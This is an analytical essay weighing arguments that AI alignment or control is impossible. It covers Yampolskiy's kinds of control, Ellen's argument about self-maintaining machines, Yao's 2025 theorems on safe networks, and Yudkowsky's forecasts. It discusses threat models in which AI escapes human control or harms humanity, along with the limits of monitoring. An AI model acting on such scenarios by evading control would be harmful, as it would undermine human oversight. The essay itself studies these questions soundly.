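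The history of the field does not support requiring researchers to prove that a problem is solvable before they work on it. Barak and colleagues had only very slight hope for indistinguishability obfuscation, but researchers found a plausible construction twelve years later. The first proof that a problem is solvable is usually a solution, so this requirement would prevent most of the work that could produce such a proof.

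It is reasonable to ask anyone who wants to build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, for evidence that people can control it. The demand makes less sense for those who only study AI, because a failed search for an algorithm wastes some researchers' time, while a failed attempt to control a superintelligence could kill everyone.

Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI can't be controlled. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case would also cover easier ones. But proving that case impossible wouldn't show that the easier ones are impossible too, a point Shimi illustrates with a comparison to running. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses. So even a valid proof about self-improving superintelligence would leave open how capable a controllable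 system could be.

### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | Some orders contradict themselves |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place | Guarantees neither control nor safety |
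| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and stops at a rest area | Guarantees neither control nor safety |
| Delegated | Drives to a gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would be good for the passenger | The AI is in control |

His argument against explicit control imagines a system that carries out every order literally and is told "Disobey!", meaning that it must not carry out this same order. If the system obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it does what the order demanded. So no system can carry out every order.

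This proof refutes any definition of control that requires a system to carry out every order people can put into words. It has little to do with AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) note in *Impossibility Results in AI* that it would also show that nobody can explicitly control another person, or even themselves. Such a definition also fails for an order to turn left and right at the same moment, which involves no self-reference.

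We can easily repair the definition by requiring the system to carry out every order that some behaviour would satisfy, and to report any order that no behaviour would satisfy. "Disobey!" is then no longer a counterexample, and the car must still stop when a passenger tells it to.

Yampolskiy's example of delegated control is a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people might have values that people today would reject, and might even conclude that nobody should have children. He argues that an AI that served them would be neither safe for us nor under our control.

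This is a serious objection to that proposal. But Yampolskiy extends it to every superintelligent adviser, arguing that an adviser with the same values as ours would not be very useful. A doctor can want exactly what her patient wants and still be useful, because she knows more about medicine.

Implicit and aligned control matter most here, because they come closest to a system that tries to do what people intend. Yampolskiy gives no separate proof against them. He treats them as compromises between the other two and calls increased autonomy "synonymous with decreased safety". His own example contradicts this, since a car that waits for a safe place to stop is both more autonomous and safer than one that stops in the middle of a motorway. Brcic and Yampolskiy say that both kinds of control need more research.

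Yampolskiy also grants that some compromise between control and autonomy could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. He doesn't count this as a solution, because he thinks nothing short of 100% safety is enough when humanity could die out. This standard is a judgement about acceptable risk, which no theorem about AI can establish. Refusing to build AI would not meet it either, because humanity could still die out from other causes.

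He quotes another writer's proof about all AI systems taken together. Suppose someone builds an AI and proves it safe. Someone else could copy the program, remove whatever makes it safe and distribute the result, or independently discover an equally capable unsafe program. If nobody can prevent this, building one aligned system does not guarantee that every other system will be aligned. But the original system is still safe, so the proof concerns how people control access to AI, not whether alignment is possible.

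### A survey of impossibility results

Yampolskiy also collects impossibility theorems from other fields and argues that a solution to the control problem would contradict several of them. Brcic and Yampolskiy list more than 40 such results and sort them into five categories:

- deduction: limits on what anyone can prove or compute, such as Turing's and Rice's theorems;
- indistinguishability: different hidden causes produce the same observations, as with the three explanations of Maria's choices;
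- induction: a limited amount of experience fits many rules, which make different predictions;
- trade-offs: no option meets every requirement, as in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting;
- intractability: a solution exists but takes too much time, memory or other resources.

The survey marks some entries as unproven, including Goodhart's law. Others hold only under conditions that real problems may not meet. The "no free lunch" theorems, for example, show that all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. Suppose a lamp has come on every time someone pressed its switch. Among all logically possible rules that fit this record, as many predict that the lamp will stay dark next time as predict that it will come on. A learner that expects it to come on does no better than chance across all those rules, but it does well in a world where lamps usually keep working.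 The survey also lists results showing that some methods do better than others on certain kinds of problem.

An impossibility theorem from another field applies to AI only if controlling AI would require doing what the theorem proves impossible. In control theory, a system is controllable if an operator can steer it into every possible state. A lift is not controllable in this sense if "every possible state" includes positions to the left and right of its shaft, but its passengers only need it to go up and down. Similarly, a safe AI must be kept out of harmful states, but people may not need to be able to steer it into every other state.

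Despite their long list, Brcic and Yampolskiy argue only that nobody can prove an AI system 100% safe, partly because nobody knows the exact laws of the physical world it acts in. They say probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but leave open how high the probability should be.

### Ellen's argument about self-sustaining machines

Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI safety, asks whether alignment is more like flight or more like perpetual motion. People tried and failed for centuries to achieve both, but only perpetual motion turned out to be impossible. Ellen recognises that this comparison can't settle the question. He suggests that funders considering spending hundreds of millions of dollars to find a solution should first spend a few million investigating whether one exists.

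Physicists can rule out perpetual motion because it would violate the laws of thermodynamics. Ellen's candidate for a similar obstacle to alignment is an argument he calls "substrate-needs convergence":

1. Companies automate their work until machines can operate, repair and manufacture all their own parts without people.
2. The parts and their software vary as the machines learn and build replacements.
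3. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them last or spread, so they become more common.
4. Artificial parts thrive in conditions very different from those people need.
5. No control system can detect and correct all these effects.
6. The environment therefore changes until people can no longer survive in it.

Unlike the convergent subgoals argument, Ellen's argument does not require any AI to have goals. He expects the process to take decades to centuries, and repeats an estimate by his mentor, Forrest Landry, that it would destroy the whole ecosystem in under 500 years. Ellen's summary omits the formal reasoning, so readers have to judge its steps as empirical claims.

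The argument's first step is a prediction about the economy. As long as people supply an essential part, they can stop supplying it, so the argument doesn't cover a model in a data centre that people maintain.

The second and third steps require differences that persist from one generation of parts to the next. Computers can copy stored data almost perfectly. If a program compares each copy with a 256-bit checksum, the chance of missing a random error is about 10⁻⁷⁷. Ellen's stronger point is that hardware also has physical side effects, which a checksum doesn't measure. Whether machines would pass these effects on reliably enough for selection to work is an open empirical question.

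In support of the fourth step, Ellen notes that computer chips work without oxygen and withstand a wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do. This shows that machines could survive in conditions that would kill us, but it doesn't show that they need such conditions, since a chip that works from −40 to 85 °C also works at 20 °C. Their needs could still conflict with ours, because oxygen corrodes metal and computers produce heat that has to go somewhere.

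The argument depends mainly on its fifth step. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 °C without tracking every molecule of air. A control system for the planet would likewise need to keep only the things people depend on, such as temperature and the composition of the air, within certain limits. Ellen agrees that the question is whether people can achieve more control than they need, but he estimates neither amount. The planet is much harder to control than a room, partly because a new pollutant may do harm before anyone thinks to measure it.

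Ellen argues that even an aligned superintelligence could not prevent the drift by monitoring for it, because monitoring takes additional components, whose side effects also need monitoring. But the total side effects can stay small even if the layers of monitoring never end. If each layer causes a tenth of the side effects of the layer below, all the extra layers together add only a ninth to the original amount. Ellen would have to show that the side effects don't shrink in this way.

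Ellen also claims that the probability of extinction approaches certainty over time. This is true if the risk stays at 0.1% a year, which adds up to 63% over a thousand years. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. Ellen's argument identifies a way the risk could persist, but it doesn't prove that the risk must add up to certainty. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's outline of an impossibility proof, which also concerns cumulative risk. The proof would have to show that an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself cannot keep its goals stable with a low cumulative probability of failure.

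### Safe networks as a set of measure zero

Two preprints from 2025 claim to prove mathematically that no advanced AI can be aligned. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) begins with a supposed paradox: developers use machine learning because they cannot write down every rule for good behaviour, but to teach a system those rules they would need examples that only a complete list could provide. The need for a complete list doesn't follow, because people can label photographs of cats without being able to write down a rule for recognising cats, and networks learn from those labels.

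The paper's main geometric theorem is that safe ReLU networks have measure zero among all possible networks. A set has measure zero if it takes up no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper takes up no area. A dart thrown at random at the paper has zero probability of hitting the line.

Yao calls a network safe if every input is at least a distance ε from the boundary where the network's behaviour becomes harmful. The network's margin is the smallest distance from any input to that boundary. Yao supposes that the safe networks take up some volume and picks a typical one. A small change to its weights can reduce its margin, so Yao concludes that unsafe networks lie arbitrarily close to it, which would be a contradiction.

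A network with one weight, *w*, shows the error. It takes an input *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs max(0, *w* × *x*). Suppose any output above 1 is harmful, and the network is safe if its margin is at least ε = 0.5. The boundary is at *x* = 1/*w*, so the margin is 1/*w* − 1, and every positive weight up to 2/3 is safe. Raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.51 reduces the margin from 1 to 0.96, but the network remains safe until *w* passes 2/3. A third of all weights between 0 and 2 are safe.

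Yao's proof assumes that the margin changes continuously with the weights. If it does, any network whose margin is above ε must be surrounded by other safe networks, which contradicts the theorem's claim that safe networks have measure zero. One of Yao's experiments also fits poorly with this claim. Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. This standard of safety is looser than the theorem's, but if safe policies had measure zero, the sample would be expected to contain none.

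Even if safe networks did have measure zero, training might still find them, because it does not sample weights at random. Suppose a network has two weights and works properly only if they are exactly 1 and 2. That pair of weights is a single point on a plane, so it has no area. Gradient descent on the squared error can halve the distance to this point at every step, whatever the starting weights, so after 20 steps the distance is less than a millionth of what it was.

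Yao also claims to prove that training almost never reaches the safe set, but the proof relies on an axiom that a typical path avoids such thin sets. The error signal determines the path that training follows, and in the example that signal leads straight to the target. Whether training finds a safe network therefore depends on whether people can provide a signal that leads to one. ARC's diamond problem is a reason to doubt that they always can, because human ratings would reward the perfect screen.

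### Catastrophes in universal approximators

In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) considers networks that can approximate any continuous function if they are large enough. Yao argues that these networks can represent wildly unstable functions and that useful tasks require such functions, so every useful network must fail catastrophically on some inputs.

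In this paper an input is safe if changing it by at most δ never changes the output by more than ε. One of the theorems states that the share of safe inputs is at most

*K* × exp(−α*C*/δ^*d*).

*C* is the size of the network and *d* is the number of inputs. Yao suggests setting *K* to 1 and estimates α at about ln 2 for ReLU networks. With these values, the limit for a network with ten units and two inputs is about 0.1% when δ = 1 and about 10⁻³⁰¹ when δ = 0.1.

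The limit changes in the wrong direction as δ shrinks. An input that withstands every change of up to 1 also withstands every change of up to 0.1, so the share of safe inputs cannot fall as δ gets smaller. Another formula in the same paper changes in the right direction and contradicts this one.

Simple counterexamples also exist. Let ten ReLU units each output max(0, *x*), where *x* is the first of two inputs, and let the network output their average. Changing the inputs by at most 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1, so every input is safe with ε = 0.1. The same kind of network could represent far less stable functions, but it doesn't have to.

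"Catastrophe" here means sensitivity to small changes, not harm. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 °C responds differently to 19.99 °C and 20.01 °C, but this harms nobody. A network that always outputs the same harmful command counts as safe by this definition. Yao calculates that the largest safe network has a size of about 0.00003, far less than a single neuron. This suggests that the definition is too strict, because one neuron can't do much damage.

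Yao recognises that networks are useful in practice and explains that ordinary inputs rarely trigger the failures. The remaining claim is that no training can remove every input on which a useful network behaves badly. That claim is plausible, since researchers keep finding small changes to images that make classifiers fail, but the theorem does not prove it.

### An AI that switches itself off

One simple counterargument is that an AI would harm nobody, however intelligent it was, if it switched itself off as soon as it started. A general proof that alignment is impossible therefore also has to require the AI to be useful, as the shutdown problem does.

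A proof that no advanced AI can be aligned has to assume that the AI is more than slightly useful. If a careful team of people answered every message an AI might receive, a table could list each possible message, including the conversation so far, with the team's answer. The table would be far too large to build, but a program that gives the same answers exists mathematically. If the team's answers are acceptable, no theorem can show that every program as useful as the team must give unacceptable ones.

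This argument has limits. A program might answer a million people at once, which could have effects that a single team's answers would not. A table also isn't trying to do anything, so the argument shows that acceptable behaviour is possible, but not that a system with the right intentions is. And the argument doesn't help anyone find a program small enough to run.

An impossibility proof has to specify how useful the system must be and how much risk is acceptable. Requiring more usefulness or accepting less risk makes the proof easier, but the result matters to fewer people. A law firm may need only a system that can do what a careful team could. A company with competitors may need one as capable and cheap as an unaligned system. Yudkowsky wants a system powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, because he expects weaker safe systems to leave that danger in place.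 If governments could enforce a ban on dangerous systems, a much less powerful AI would be enough.

### Yudkowsky's view of the danger

Yudkowsky is among the best-known pessimists about alignment, but he does not think it is impossible in principle. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to ReLU units, which are simpler than the units most early neural networks used and work much better, but took decades to become popular.

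Nobody has yet written a textbook on how to align advanced AI, and Yudkowsky thinks researchers will not get the chance to write it by trial and error. They can experiment on weak systems, but some problems may appear only in a system capable of killing everyone, in which case nobody would survive the first failure to learn from it. He also expects other developers to catch up with the leader within a few years, which leaves little time. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances if researchers had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failure.

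The standards behind these arguments differ greatly:

| Source | What the AI must be | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | A superintelligence that improves itself | None |
| Ellen | Machinery that maintains itself without people | Below some agreed limit, over centuries |
| Yao, on universal approximators | A network that is useful for real tasks | Almost no inputs where a tiny change has a large effect |
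| Yudkowsky | Able to stop others from building dangerous AI | Less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people |

Yudkowsky would accept far more risk than Yampolskiy but still expects people to fail, so objections to demanding perfect safety do not apply to his argument. It depends on forecasts that tests on weaker systems will not reveal the decisive problems, that one failure will be fatal, and that developers will not agree to wait.

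Other people disagree with these forecasts. Yampolskiy quotes two writers' personal judgements. Baumann put the chance of alignment in a narrow sense at about 80%, partly because he expected large investments once the problem became apparent. The other writer gave about a 1% chance that humanity would align a fully automated system within 20 years.

"Alignment is impossible" can thus mean different things, with different consequences for whether to build advanced AI:

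| What is impossible | What would make building acceptable | What to do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Any system that is useful enough and safe enough | Only a lower requirement for usefulness or a higher tolerance for risk | Ban such systems permanently and build weaker ones |
| Aligning such a system with known methods | A new method | Stop scaling up the known methods and look for others |
| Aligning it in the time available | More time, used for research | Delay dangerous systems and continue the research |

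All of these arguments are reasons for a company not to build such a system next year, but they differ on what a pause could achieve. If time is the only obstacle, a pause can end once researchers have a solution. If the known methods are the obstacle, a pause helps only if people use it to look for new ones. If no solution exists, waiting will never make the system safe, and any ban has to last as long as people are able to build it.
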